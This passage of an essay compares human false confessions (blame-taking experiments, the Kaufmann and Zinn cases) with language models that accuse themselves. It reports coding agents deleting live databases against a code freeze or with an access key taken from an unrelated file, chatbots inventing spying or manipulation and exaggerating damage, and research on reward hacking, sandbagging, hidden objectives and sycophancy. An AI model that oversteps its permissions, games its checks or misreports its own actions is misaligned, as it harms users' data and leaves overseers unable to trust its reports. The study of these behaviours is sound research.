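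Rewards made no detectable difference. In the first experiment, some drivers offered €50, and others promised to tell friends or family about the good deed. In the second, drivers offered €400 or the participant's favourite meal, which they would cook themselves. Among participants in the second experiment who remembered the offer correctly, 38.0 percent of those offered money would take the blame, compared with 35.6 percent of those offered the meal and 37.7 percent of those offered nothing. Only one blame-taker in each experiment said the reward had been convincing.

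The groups were small, so the experiments could have missed a real difference of ten or fifteen percentage points. Money clearly persuades some people outside the laboratory, because German websites list strangers who will accept an entry in the traffic register for a fee. The experiments did not include strangers, and an offer of cash may seem insulting from a brother but not from a stranger.

In the first experiment, 85 percent of the blame-takers said they agreed because the driver had more to lose, which was the most common reason. In the second, 69 percent selected that reason, and 70 percent said that the driver was important to them, an option the first experiment had not offered. The driver stood to lose a licence, while the participant would only have gained a minor record, so the lie reduced the total punishment. Over half of the blame-takers in each experiment also thought that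 the driver would do the same for them. Those who refused mostly said that they were honest people. In the second experiment, more than half of them also objected that taking the blame was illegal, and 44 percent thought the driver would not learn from the mistake.

### When the blame is real

It is easy to say you would take the blame for someone in a hypothetical case. Participants in Schneider and colleagues' study signed nothing and faced no official, and most doubted that the person they had in mind would ever put them in such a situation. Only 43 of the 443 said anything similar had happened to them.

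Schneider and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants could take the blame for someone they had just met, who was secretly working for the researchers. Seventeen percent did so before any interrogation, not far below the 23 or 24 percent who said they would do it for an acquaintance. People may therefore not exaggerate their willingness very much, though the two studies involved different kinds of misconduct.

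They also cite a survey of college students in which 61 percent of those who had been in a position to take the blame for someone had done it, usually for a friend or partner. In a survey of people in treatment for drug or alcohol problems, those who had taken the blame reported more offers of a reward than those who had refused, which suggests that rewards may matter more than the speeding experiments indicate.

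Schell-Leugers and colleagues (2021) ran field studies in which participants could accept actual blame instead of imagining it. According to Kassin and colleagues, several participants volunteered to take responsibility for the misconduct of another member of their group. This description doesn't give a rate, but the result shows that some people do this without an interrogator, and not only on a questionnaire. An ethical experiment could not go much further, because researchers cannot let a volunteer go to prison for someone else.

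### Why famous murders are different

None of these studies sampled people who had confessed to famous murders. The offences were mostly minor. In the survey of German patients, respondents reported false confessions to property offences 15 times and to homicide twice.

The speeding story also differs from a murder case because the lie made the punishment lighter. A false confession to murder usually just moves a long prison sentence from one person to another, so one of the most common reasons for taking the blame in the experiments no longer applies. Schneider and colleagues expect far fewer people to take the blame for serious crimes, though they think people would still be most willing to do it for relatives.

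More importantly, a person who wants to protect a culprit normally has to know who it is, and very few people who read about an unsolved murder do. However famous the crime becomes, the possible protectors are limited to the murderer's own circle, while the number of people who might confess for other reasons grows with the audience.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. If a murderer has 20 relatives and friends who know what he did, and each has a 1-in-20 chance of confessing in his place, then on average one of them will confess to protect him. Suppose also that one in every 2.5 million strangers who hear of the crime confesses for some other reason, roughly the rate in the Black Dahlia case up to 1960.

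| People who hear of the crime | Expected protectors | Expected other confessors | Protectors' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.004 | 99.6% |
| 1 million | 1 | 0.4 | 71% |
| 100 million | 1 | 40 | 2% |

The real numbers are unknown, and one protector per murder is surely too many, but even with a smaller number, protectors' share of the false confessions would fall as the audience grew. Kassin and colleagues' opinion that protecting someone is perhaps the most common motive could therefore be right for voluntary false confessions in general but wrong for notorious crimes that many people confess to. Minnie Sepulveda and the other Black Dahlia confessors described earlier are not known to have been protecting anyone.

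### Günther Kaufmann

People do sometimes take the blame for a killing. Günther Kaufmann was a German actor who had appeared in many of Rainer Werner Fassbinder's films. According to filmportal.de's *Günther Kaufmann*, prosecutors charged him with murdering his tax consultant in 2001, and in 2002 a court convicted him of a homicide connected with robbery and extortion and sentenced him to 15 years. He had confessed but claimed the death was an accident, according to DW's *German actor Kaufmann dies*.

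In early 2003 it emerged that Kaufmann had not committed the crime. The real offenders were his wife Alexandra, a former lover of hers and two accomplices, according to Schneider and colleagues. Alexandra was terminally ill and had cheated the tax consultant out of about 500,000 euros to help pay for medical treatment. Kaufmann said he had wanted to protect her. He left prison in November 2003, after two and a half years, and a court acquitted him in January 2005.

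His explanation is more credible than most because it does not depend only on his word. Investigators identified the real offenders, including his wife. The reasoning of the speeding experiments may also apply to him. His dying wife would have spent the rest of her life in custody, while he might have hoped for a fairly short sentence by saying he had killed someone by accident.

It is less clear why he did not save himself once she was dead. DW reports that she died before his trial began, while Schneider and colleagues say she died during it. In either case, the unexpected discovery of the other offenders freed him. He may have wanted to protect her reputation, or he may have realised that courts seldom believe a confessor who changes his story.

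Kaufmann fits the surveys well, except that he was shielding his wife, and Schneider and colleagues excluded romantic partners from their experiments. They do mention a study in which several women in prison said they had taken the blame for their partners. Kaufmann is a poor model for the Lindbergh confessors because he was involved through his own household rather than choosing a famous crime from the newspapers, and his case made headlines largely because he was a well-known actor.

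### George Zinn

George Zinn confessed to shooting Charlie Kirk about two minutes after it happened, and police say he did so to help the gunman. If they are right, this is a rare case of someone taking the blame for someone else in a publicized murder. It is also unusual because Zinn does not seem to have known the gunman. The sheriff's office found no evidence that the two colluded, according to KSL's *Man claimed to shoot Charlie Kirk to 'draw attention from the real shooter'*.

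When a detective asked Zinn where the gun was, he refused to say and repeated his demand that the officer shoot him. Bystanders threatened him as the detective handcuffed him. At the campus police station, he still asked for a lawyer after officers told him they did not believe he was the gunman. He later said he had done it to draw attention away from the real shooter. Police then took him to a hospital for chest pain, where he told an officer he was glad he had made the claim "so the real suspect could get away".

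Zinn's claim occupied several officers who could have been securing the scene or looking for the gunman, and video of his arrest convinced many people online that police had caught the killer. Police did not take Tyler Robinson, the 22-year-old whom prosecutors later charged with the murder, into custody until late the next day, though nobody has shown that Zinn's claim caused any of that delay.

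Prosecutors charged Zinn with obstruction of justice as a second-degree felony. On 29 January 2026, under a plea deal, he pleaded no contest to a reduced third-degree charge, accepting a conviction without formally admitting guilt. Judge Thomas Low sentenced him to zero to five years in prison, according to KSL's *Utah man who falsely claimed he shot Charlie Kirk sentenced to prison*. Zinn also pleaded guilty to two counts of sexual exploitation of a minor over child sexual abuse images investigators found on his phone. He received one to 15 years for each count and will serve all three terms at the same time. The parole board will decide how long he stays in prison, Deseret News reports.

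KSL also reports that Zinn admitted he had intended to hinder or delay the investigation. The admission is limited evidence of his motive, because the charge concerned intent to obstruct the police, and a defendant who takes a plea deal has a reason to accept the prosecution's version. A person can also want to mislead the police without caring whether the murderer escapes.

His own words and history suggest several other motives:

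| Evidence | Motive it suggests |
|---|---|
| He repeatedly asked officers to shoot him | A wish to die |
| He later said he wanted the real shooter to get away | Protecting the gunman |
| He told an officer he "wanted to be a martyr for the person who was shot" | A wish to matter, or sympathy with Kirk |
| He had disrupted public events for decades | Attention |
| He offered in 2013 to help place bombs at a marathon | Attention |

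The second and third statements are hard to reconcile, because someone who wanted to be a martyr for Charlie Kirk would not normally want Kirk's killer to escape. Zinn may have been confused, or he may have been trying out different explanations on different officers.

Zinn's history strongly supports attention as a motive. He was a familiar figure in Utah politics, known for turning up at speeches, protests and the Sundance Film Festival and sometimes getting arrested there. He was the first person security guards threw out of a new Salt Lake City shopping mall when it opened in 2012, according to KPCW's *Utah political 'gadfly' George Zinn arrested, released after Charlie Kirk shooting* (2025). His marathon offer is especially relevant because, twelve years before Kirk's death, he had already responded to a notorious attack by presenting himself as a potential attacker. Shortly after the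 Boston Marathon bombing, he emailed the organisers of the Salt Lake City Marathon to ask whether they needed anyone to help place bombs near the finish line. Prosecutors charged him with making a threat of terrorism, and he pleaded guilty to a lesser offence.

The evidence does not support the explanation a follower of Reik might give, that Zinn wanted punishment for a different crime, the images on his phone. He at first refused to let investigators search the phone, and a man who wanted to be caught would be expected to allow it. There is also no sign that he felt guilty about the images before the shooting.

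His behavior before anyone questioned his motives suggests that he wanted attention and wished to die. He asked the police to shoot him before anyone had asked why he was confessing, and in the minutes after a shooting an officer might well have done it. He talked of helping the gunman after the police had stopped believing him, when saying that he had deliberately fooled them was a way to keep a part in the story. He may have meant it, but those later remarks are the only evidence that he was protecting the gunman.

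## Language models that accuse themselves: incidents and measured rates, 2023 to 2026

George Zinn accused himself before anyone had asked him a question. A language model can hardly do that, because it normally generates text only in reply to something. It is more useful to classify a model's self-accusations by how far they go beyond the user's request. An elicited self-accusation answers a direct question or charge, such as "Did you delete my files?" A volunteered one goes beyond what the user asked for, as when a user requests a news summary and the model adds that it has been spying on them. A single reply can contain both kinds.

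### Bing's webcams

In February 2023 Microsoft gave a small group of users access to a chatbot in its search engine, Bing. Tangermann's *Bing AI Claims It Spied on Microsoft Employees Through Their Webcams* reports that a staff member at the news site The Verge asked it for a "juicy story". *Bing Unbound*, a roundup of the chatbot's early behaviour, describes the request as one for inside gossip about Microsoft. The chatbot replied that it had watched Microsoft's developers through their laptop webcams and seen them flirting and complaining about their bosses. It added that it could hack the developers' devices without anyone noticing.

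The user had asked for gossip, which did not have to involve a crime, so the chatbot volunteered both the crime and its own guilt. The confession was almost certainly false. Axios' *Bing chatbot's freakouts show AI's wild side* (2023) says that the chatbot almost certainly could not do such a thing, and there is no sign that Microsoft had connected it to anyone's camera. Microsoft did not mention webcams in its statement to the press, saying only that the chatbot could give unexpected or inaccurate answers for various reasons, such as the length of a conversation.

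It is less clear that the reply was a confession at all. A chatbot asked for a juicy story may produce fiction, which is not a confession even when written in the first person. The Verge acknowledged in *Microsoft’s Bing is an emotionally manipulative liar, and people love it* (2023) that its own staff member was steering the chatbot.

Fiction is a less plausible explanation for an answer that the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord received, because he had not asked for a story. TweakTown's *AI threatens revenge by exposing personal information to ruin a reputation* reports that Ord asked the chatbot whether it could watch developers through their webcams. It answered that it had done so "a few times" when it was "curious or bored". However, his question already contained the accusation. If he asked it after The Verge had published its article, the chatbot may also have found the claim in a web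 search.

### Eugene Torres and 12 other people

Eugene Torres, a 42-year-old accountant in Manhattan, used ChatGPT for spreadsheets and legal advice. In May 2025 he began talking to it about the theory that people live in a computer simulation, according to The Star's *They asked an AI chatbot questions. The answers sent them spiraling* (2025), which reprints part of a New York Times investigation. Torres said the chatbot distorted his sense of reality and almost killed him.

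Torres eventually accused ChatGPT of lying. Gizmodo reports that it admitted manipulating him, and the title of Abdullahi (2025), *'I Manipulated. I Lied'*, comes from that admission. ChatGPT then said it had tried to "break" 12 other people in the same way and had succeeded, and encouraged Torres to tell journalists.

Torres prompted the first part of this answer by accusing the chatbot. If his account is right, that part was also roughly true, since the chatbot had told him false and dangerous things. But "manipulated" implies a plan, and a transcript of false statements does not prove there was one.

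ChatGPT itself added the 12 other people, and the number appears to have no source. The chatbot cannot read other users' conversations, so it had no way to get information about any such people. Other people did describe similar experiences with ChatGPT, including a sleepless mother with an eight-week-old baby and a federal employee whose job was at risk. The claim that Torres was not alone was therefore correct, much as a false confessor may correctly guess a detail withheld from the public.

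### Two deleted databases

Coding agents are language models that write software and run it. In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was in his ninth day of testing an agent made by the company Replit when he found that it had deleted a live database. He had told it to make no more changes without permission, an order known as a code freeze. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* quotes him asking the agent whether it had deleted the entire database without permission during the freeze.

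The agent said yes and listed the instructions it had broken. It wrote that it had destroyed months of work and reported losing the records of 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies. When Lemkin asked it to score itself on a catastrophe scale, it gave itself 95 out of 100.

The agent confessed to a real deletion but exaggerated the damage. Fortune (2025) reports that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable. But the agent also said that it had destroyed every version of the database and that restoring an earlier one was impossible. Lemkin tried anyway and succeeded, according to his posts, which LatestLY reproduces. The Stack quotes documentation that says a rollback covers database changes. A user who believed the agent might have given up on recoverable data.

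The agent's account of its motive is harder to assess. When Lemkin asked why it had deleted the database, it answered that it had "panicked instead of thinking". According to Fortune, it said that it panicked in response to database queries that returned nothing. Replit's logs could confirm whether queries came back empty just before the deletion, but not whether the agent panicked. Nothing except the agent's own words supports its explanation, which is also the sort of excuse a human programmer might give.

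By then the conversation may already have contained many accusations. The day before, Lemkin had made the agent write an email apologizing for earlier mistakes. In *Do not yell at the language model*, Goedecke infers from Lemkin's posts that he routinely pressed the agent until it admitted to making things up.

A similar case followed on April 24, 2026, at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. Its coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a test environment when a login problem stopped it. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the agent found an access key in an unrelated file and used it to delete storage at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. This erased the live database and its backups. Railway later restored the data.

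The founder, Jer Crane, posted the agent's reply under the title *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. He says the agent wrote it when he asked it to explain itself. The agent wrote that it had violated every principle it had been given, had guessed instead of checking, and had not understood what it was doing. Gizmodo's *Claude-Powered Agent Apparently Deletes Company Database, Debases Itself Further in Confession* highlights the reply's grovelling tone.

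Most of this confession was accurate, and the record of the agent's commands could confirm that it had acted without being asked. Whether it "understood" the command is as hard to check as whether Replit's agent panicked. The confession also did not fully explain the accident. Crane put much of the blame on the two companies, because Railway's system had allowed the deletion without requiring confirmation and had kept the backups too close to the data. An agent that takes all the blame can draw attention away from faults like these.

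### An apology written to order

In early January 2026, several news organisations reported that Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, had apologised for generating a sexualised image of two young girls. Techdirt's *Journalistic Malpractice* (2026) points out that a user had told Grok to write "a heartfelt apology note". When someone else requested a defiant non-apology, Grok wrote one that dismissed the complaints and told critics to log off.

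The misconduct behind the apology was real, since people were using Grok to make large numbers of sexualised images of women and girls without their consent. But Grok also wrote that xAI was reviewing the problem, and there was no evidence of that. Days later, according to Techdirt, WIRED counted at least 90 images of women in swimsuits or various states of undress that Grok had published in less than five minutes.

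Some reporters nevertheless treated the text as news about the company. *Grok Can't Apologize. Grok Isn't Sentient* collects examples, including a CNBC report that Grok said it was "urgently fixing" the issue. Grok had written a remorseful statement when one user asked for it and a contemptuous one when another user did, so neither was evidence of what xAI thought or planned.

The Intercept describes a 2026 test in which the criminologist Paul Heaton accused ChatGPT of hacking his email. ChatGPT correctly denied it until Heaton invented evidence, which he attributed to a real OpenAI employee, and drafted a statement that it would accept. He was deliberately copying police interrogation tactics, so the result resembles a police-induced false confession rather than a voluntary one.

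In the other cases, the admissions that users had asked for were mostly true, but the details that the models added were mostly false or impossible to check. People usually accuse a coding agent of deleting a database after they have found it missing, so the agent's "yes" is likely to be correct whatever produced it, but they had no such evidence for the added details. These few cases, which reporters chose because they were striking, cannot show how often models accuse themselves falsely.

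### How often models falsely say yes

The best figures come from *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a paper from the AI Security Institute, a research body of the British government. The paper mainly tests lie detectors for language models, but it also examines whether an investigator could simply ask a model about its hidden aims. Cooney, Africa and Irving asked a series of leading yes/no questions of Llama 3.3 70B, which Meta released in December 2024 and researchers often use for such work.

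By their count, the model falsely confessed on 4 of 22 questions. It claimed to have a hidden objective, to have a goal that users were not meant to know about, to have a hidden goal related to how it is evaluated, and to aim to do whatever it believed reward models rate highly. A reward model is a program that scores another model's answers during training. The model denied wanting to gain power over humanity, take over the world or cause suffering. It also denied having a "secret objective", although it had claimed to have a "hidden" one, so its answers seem to have depended more on the wording than on any stable belief about itself.

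The figure of 4 in 22 understates how often the model falsely confessed. The published list has 21 questions, but six are harmless, such as whether developers trained the model to help users, which leaves 15 accusing questions. The false-confession rate, the share of accusing questions to which an innocent model answers yes, was therefore 4 in 15, or 27 percent. One of the four answers is debatable, because developers do train assistants to produce answers that score well.

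Cooney and colleagues put the same questions to a version of Llama that other researchers had given a real hidden objective by training it to exploit flaws in reward models.

| Answers to the 15 accusing questions | Ordinary Llama 3.3 70B | Version with a real hidden objective |
|---|---|---|
| True admissions | 0 | 3 |
| False admissions | 4 | 1 |
| True denials | 11 | 3 |
| False denials | 0 | 8 |

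Both models answered yes four times. The guilty model made one false admission, that it secretly wanted to take over the world. An investigator who only counted admissions could not have distinguished the two models, so Cooney and colleagues consider self-reports from this model too unreliable for real audits.

Other models falsely confessed less often. On 11 questions about sandbagging (deliberately performing badly on tests), Llama 3.3 70B made three false admissions, the smaller Llama 3.1 8B made six, and Google's Gemma 3 27B and two open models from OpenAI made none. More capable models do not always confess less, since Gemma 3 27B ranks below Llama 3.3 70B on the general ability index the researchers used.

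The largest question set covered four traits, with 40 questions on each. The table shows how often three models admitted to traits that nobody had trained them to have.

| Trait | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen 3.5 27B | Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventing citations | 20.0% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Dodging requests that could harm animals | 20.0% | 0% | 2.5% |
| Flattering one company's researchers | 20.0% | 0% | 2.5% |
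| Promoting itself | 17.5% | 0% | 2.5% |
| All 160 questions | 19.4% | 0.6% | 2.5% |

Alibaba's two Qwen models are newer than Llama and much smaller. The gap between 31 false admissions and one or four is too wide to be luck, even though many of the questions are similar. Some of the admissions may have been partly true, however, because many language models invent citations without being specially trained to, and some of the questions asked about this.

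A language model therefore need not confess falsely as often as Llama did. But none of the models compared was among the strongest of 2026, so the figures do not show how the leading chatbots would answer.

### Models that admit too little

*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) found the opposite error. Blandfort and Pawar ran nine models from six companies through nine sets of tests on behavior such as lying under pressure, cheating to get a better score and giving in to a user who is wrong. They then asked each model to predict how often it would behave in these ways. They ran three of the strongest models both with and without step-by-step reasoning.

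The models could barely predict their own behaviour. The correlation between predicted and actual behaviour was 0.04, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match. It rose to 0.24 when the researchers showed the models the exact test questions, and to 0.28 when they asked about capable AI agents in general. The models therefore seemed to be drawing on a general idea of how AI systems behave rather than any special knowledge of themselves.

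The models also tended to underestimate rates of harmful behaviour. Their predictions averaged 19 percentage points below the measured rates, and 42 points below on one test of misuse. Their estimates were 15 points lower when the question was about "you" than when it was about AI agents in general.

This study also tested Llama 3.3 70B. When the researchers asked how often it would abandon a correct answer after a user pushed back, it predicted 0 percent for every subject, but it sometimes did so in the tests. The model that had falsely confessed to a hidden objective therefore also denied an ordinary weakness.

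Cooney and colleagues asked yes-or-no questions about secret aims, while Blandfort and Pawar asked how often specific bad behaviour occurs. Nobody has put both kinds of question to the same wide range of models, so it is too early to say whether models generally confess too much or too little.

### Models that describe themselves accurately

Self-accusations can also be right. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) further trained three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on either 800 trivia questions with wrong answers or 6,000 programming tasks with insecure code. Earlier research had found that such narrow training can make a model harmful in general, an effect called emergent misalignment. The researchers then trained the same models on correct answers or secure code to undo the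 damage.

At each stage, the researchers measured how harmful the models' replies were. They also asked the models to rate themselves, for example as good or evil and as honest or dishonest, without giving them examples of their own behaviour. Both scores run from 0 to 1. The original models rated themselves 0.04, the harmful ones 0.53 and the corrected ones 0.19. The next table compares the self-ratings with measured harmfulness for each kind of training.

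| Models | Measured harmfulness | Self-rating |
|---|---|---|
| After wrong trivia | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| After insecure code | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Corrected after wrong trivia | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| Corrected after insecure code | 0.24 | 0.23 |

Across all 15 versions, the correlation between self-rating and measured harmfulness was 0.79, far higher than anything Blandfort and Pawar found for self-prediction. The exception was the models in the third row, which were still quite harmful but rated themselves almost as well-behaved as the originals.

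Part of this result could arise without any self-knowledge. A model that has learned to answer trivia questions wrongly may also give the wrong answer, "evil", when someone asks whether it is good or evil. After training on correct answers, it would answer "good" again. This would explain why the corrected trivia models improved more in their self-ratings than in their behaviour. It does not explain the insecure code models as easily, because nobody had trained them to answer questions wrongly.

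The study also covers an extreme change. A model can presumably detect that training has made it broadly harmful more easily than it can estimate how often it backs down in arguments about chemistry.

### Training a model to confess

OpenAI has tried to make self-reports more reliable by rewarding honesty directly. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment with a version of GPT-5 Thinking. It works as follows:

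1. The model answers a user's request in the normal way.
2. A separate instruction then asks for a confession, which is a report on that answer.
3. The model lists the instructions it should have followed, says whether it followed each one, and notes anything it was unsure about.
4. During training, a second model scores the report for honesty alone. The score has no effect on the reward for the original answer.

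A model that cheated on the task and confesses keeps whatever reward the cheating earned and earns a second one for admitting it. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, compare this to a tip line where people can turn themselves in and still collect the reward.

Researchers who train models to confess expect them to learn honesty because it is usually easier than lying. Suppose a model has cheated and a false denial would fool the judge half the time. Admitting the cheating earns more reward on average as long as the judge accepts a true admission more than half the time, which it should, because the model can point to exactly what it did. In one test, the model had to write sentences of 12 and 18 words. It learned to fool a weak judge by printing "(12)" after sentences of a different length. Although the same judge scored the confessions, they became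 more accurate during training, and the model eventually admitted nearly every failure.

OpenAI reports that, averaged over tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess 4.4 percent of the time. OpenAI's wording implies that this is a share of all answers, including those in which the model behaved well. The figure alone therefore does not show how likely the model is to confess when it has misbehaved. The model would have failed to confess about 9 percent of its misbehaviour if it misbehaved in half of the answers, and 22 percent if it misbehaved in a fifth.

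False confessions are the other risk, because a judge that accepts admissions too readily would teach a model to make them up. OpenAI counts a case as a false positive when the model followed its instructions but confessed to breaking them. OpenAI gives no rate for these in the text of its announcement, saying only that confessions are very likely to be accurate and that most errors come from honest confusion. Barak and colleagues analysed a later training run and found that, when no bad behaviour had occurred, the model usually either said so or did not mention the behaviour. Confession training made little difference in these cases. This is reassuring, but "usually" is consistent with a false confession rate anywhere from 1 percent to 30 percent or more.

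The results also include partial confessions. In tests of sandbagging, the model had a reason to score badly, because it had read that developers would not release it if it scored above 50 percent. In some borderline cases it admitted to giving wrong answers but did not admit its motive, which was to stay below the limit.

### Nobody has counted the volunteers

Researchers obtained all these rates by asking models for a yes or no, a percentage, a rating or a report, and then checking the answer. Barak and colleagues acknowledge that a model may confess honestly in answer to the questions people ask but not to the ones they did not think of.

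There appears to be no published measurement of how often language models volunteer self-accusations, true or false. Elicited rates are a poor substitute, because a model that answers yes to a leading question may never raise the subject itself. Llama's 27 percent, for example, describes its answers to leading questions about hidden aims. Similarly, the share of interrogated suspects who confess falsely does not show how many people volunteer false confessions.

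A proper study would take a large random sample of ordinary conversations, pick out every self-accusation that went beyond the user's request, and compare each one with logs of what the model had done. AI companies have the necessary records but would have to protect users' privacy.

Such a study would need a very large sample if volunteered self-accusations are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot holds 100 million conversations a day and falsely accuses itself unasked in one of every 10 million. A researcher who read a million conversations would probably find none. Users would still see ten false self-accusations a day, and a few posted screenshots would be enough to make the behaviour look common.

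## Which human motives have counterparts in language models

When language models write self-accusations, they often include a human motive. Bing's chatbot wrote that it had been "curious or bored", and Replit's agent wrote that it had panicked. A system trained on human writing can generate such explanations whatever caused its behaviour, so they are poor evidence of the cause. A more useful approach is to identify what each motive does in a person, then look for something in the model with the same function.

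A motive makes a confession more likely, but also makes it depend on circumstances. A man who confesses for attention should lose interest if nobody is listening, and a man who confesses to protect his brother has no reason to continue once his brother is safe. A language model's self-accusations could depend on circumstances in the same way whether or not the model has feelings, and none of the experiments described here can show whether it has them.

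A real counterpart to a motive would also have to operate while the model writes its reply, so that the model accuses itself only when doing so would achieve something. Training makes high-scoring kinds of reply more common, but the finished model may go on producing them without pursuing any aim.

| Motive | What it requires in a person | Nearest thing in a model |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | A wish to be noticed, and the expectation that confessing will help | Training that rewards replies users like |
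| Guilt | Distress about one's own act, and a wish for punishment or repair | Apologies, sometimes with an attempt at repair |
| Protecting someone else | Knowing who did it, caring about that person, and expecting the confession to help | Taking the blame for a mistake by a user or another model |
| Confusing fantasy with fact | A memory of something imagined that seems real | Mistaking where a piece of text or an idea came from |

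### Attention

The scores used in training come from people or other programs. If users provide some of the scores, training favours whatever users like, which may include flattery.

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users and agreed with them so readily that OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, OpenAI explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, a model's tendency to say what the user seems to want to hear.

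Sycophancy could lead a model to confess falsely. A user who accuses a model of lying or spying usually seems to want a "yes", and a model trained to please may give one. Training on ratings might also favour dramatic replies, because some users would rather read about a sinister secret than get a dull answer. OpenAI's account supports only the first idea, since the update's main fault was excessive agreement, not drama. Users may also dislike a chatbot that claims to have spied on people, in which case training on their ratings would discourage such claims.

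Neither kind of training would show that the model wants attention. A catchy song spreads because people enjoy it, even though it has no desire for listeners. Similarly, a model could produce replies that hold people's interest without anything inside it tracking whether they are interested.

People who seek attention also tend to take the initiative. George Zinn emailed the organisers of a marathon, and Joseph Dumais filled his pockets with newspaper clippings. Most chatbots can only reply, so they have little chance to do anything similar. ChatGPT did encourage Eugene Torres to tell journalists about its supposed manipulation of 12 other people. This looks like a bid for publicity, though going to the press is also a natural next step in any story about such a confession. If an agent with its own email account sent a false confession to a newspaper without being asked, that would be much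 better evidence of attention-seeking.

A test could separate the effect of training from a wish for attention. Researchers would train one copy of a model on users' ratings and another on scores from graders who check facts, then count how often each falsely accuses itself. False self-accusations may be too rare to count in ordinary conversation, so the researchers would need prompts that invite them, such as requests for gossip about the developer. If only the copy trained on users' ratings made many false self-accusations, that would be evidence that the training causes them.

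The researchers would then tell the models in some conversations that a journalist was going to publish the reply, and in others that a program would delete it unread. Even if the models accused themselves more often when they expected publication, they might only be writing what people typically tell journalists. A third condition would therefore promise more readers for a dull, truthful reply than for a confession, so that someone who wanted attention would choose the dull reply.

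### Guilt

Developers can train a model to sound guilty. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) gave three small models 11 personalities, including sarcastic, poetic and "remorseful" ones. They defined each personality with about ten first-person statements. In one statement for the remorseful personality, the assistant immediately takes the blame for misunderstandings, "even when the human might be at fault".

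The training had two stages. In the first, a larger model answered questions while following the ten statements, and the small model learned to prefer those answers to its own. In the second, the small model wrote 10,000 reflections on its own character and held 2,000 conversations with a copy of itself, and the researchers trained it on both. Afterwards they asked the remorseful version of Llama 3.1 8B which five historical figures it would invite to dinner. The model began its answer with "I must confess", said it was quite unqualified to decide, and apologised repeatedly for its choices.

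The model had done nothing wrong, so its remorse cannot have come from any misdeed. The trained personalities were also hard to remove. When Maiya and colleagues told the models to stop role-playing and answer naturally, a program that had learned to recognise the 11 personalities could still usually identify the right one. Personalities created only by instruction tended to disappear under the same treatment. If a model still expresses guilt after an interviewer tells it to drop the act, this may therefore reflect only how the developer trained it, and is not enough to show that the guilt is real.

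The three models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and developers of commercial assistants presumably do not aim for such grovelling behaviour. But a milder version of the same training could explain why some assistants apologise so much.

In Lee (2026), *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, six models had to explain their own mistakes. The models first tried to match three short answers to the question "What is happiness? Are you happy?" with the age and sex of their writers, who were 17, 28 and 45. The 17-year-old had written formally, and several models usually attributed his answer to an adult. In 603 sessions, Lee then revealed who had written each answer and asked the model to explain its choices.

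The models blamed the text or the set-up in only 4 of the 603 explanations. Lee did not count how many of the other 599 contained self-blame, and some may not have, since many of the sessions contained no mistake. Lee did count explanations that contained a word beginning with "stereotyp", which usually appeared to be self-criticism in the passages that Lee read.

| Model | Correct matches, with no hints | Average stated confidence | Explanations mentioning stereotypes |
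|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | 18 of 96 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | 10 of 52 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | 16 of 114 |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | 5 of 113 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 25% | 86% | 2 of 114 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | 68 of 114 |

Random guessing would get a third of the matches right. DeepSeek V4 was the least accurate and most confident model, but by far the most self-critical. It began 108 of its 114 explanations by thanking the user. It had more mistakes to explain than the best models, but Grok 4.5 and GPT-4o made almost as many and hardly ever mentioned stereotypes, so the difference seems to be mainly one of style. Lee concludes that such explanations are better understood as a genre of plausible text than as reports of how the model reached its answer.

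These results come from three short texts on one topic. Lee asked for the explanations, so the explanations do not show how often a model would criticise itself unprompted. Because each session started afresh, DeepSeek V4 could not apply what it had written about its mistakes to the next attempt.

Guilt affects how people act as well as what they say. In Nelissen and Zeelenberg's experiment, Dutch students who felt guilty did not punish themselves if they could compensate their partner. A counterpart in a model should therefore appear mainly when the model is at fault and lead it to repair the harm. In *From Apology to Action*, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) tested both predictions with the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. A player who defects while the other cooperates gets no penalty, and the cooperator gets 10 penalty points.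 Both get a small penalty if they both cooperate and a larger one if they both defect.

The researchers told two copies of the same model how the last round had ended. Each copy decided whether to apologise, saw the other's decision, and then chose its next move. The table's first column of figures covers cases where the models also had information about an earlier round, and shows how much more often they apologised after betraying the other player than after being betrayed. The second shows how often they cooperated after apologising for a betrayal, with or without that information.

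| Model | Extra apologies when at fault (percentage points) | Cooperated after apologising for a betrayal |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97 | 99% |
| GPT-5.5 | 95 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14 | 73% |
| Mistral Large 3 | −11 | 48% |

Gemini and GPT-5.5 behaved much as a guilty person should. They apologised when they were at fault, hardly ever did so when the other player was, and nearly always cooperated after apologising. Claude followed the same pattern more weakly. When it did not apologise for a betrayal, it cooperated only 41 percent of the time. Mistral apologised slightly more often when it had been betrayed than when it had betrayed the other player, and its apologies predicted little about its next move. Even when it gave "repair trust" as its reason for apologising after a betrayal, both players defected in about half of the next rounds.

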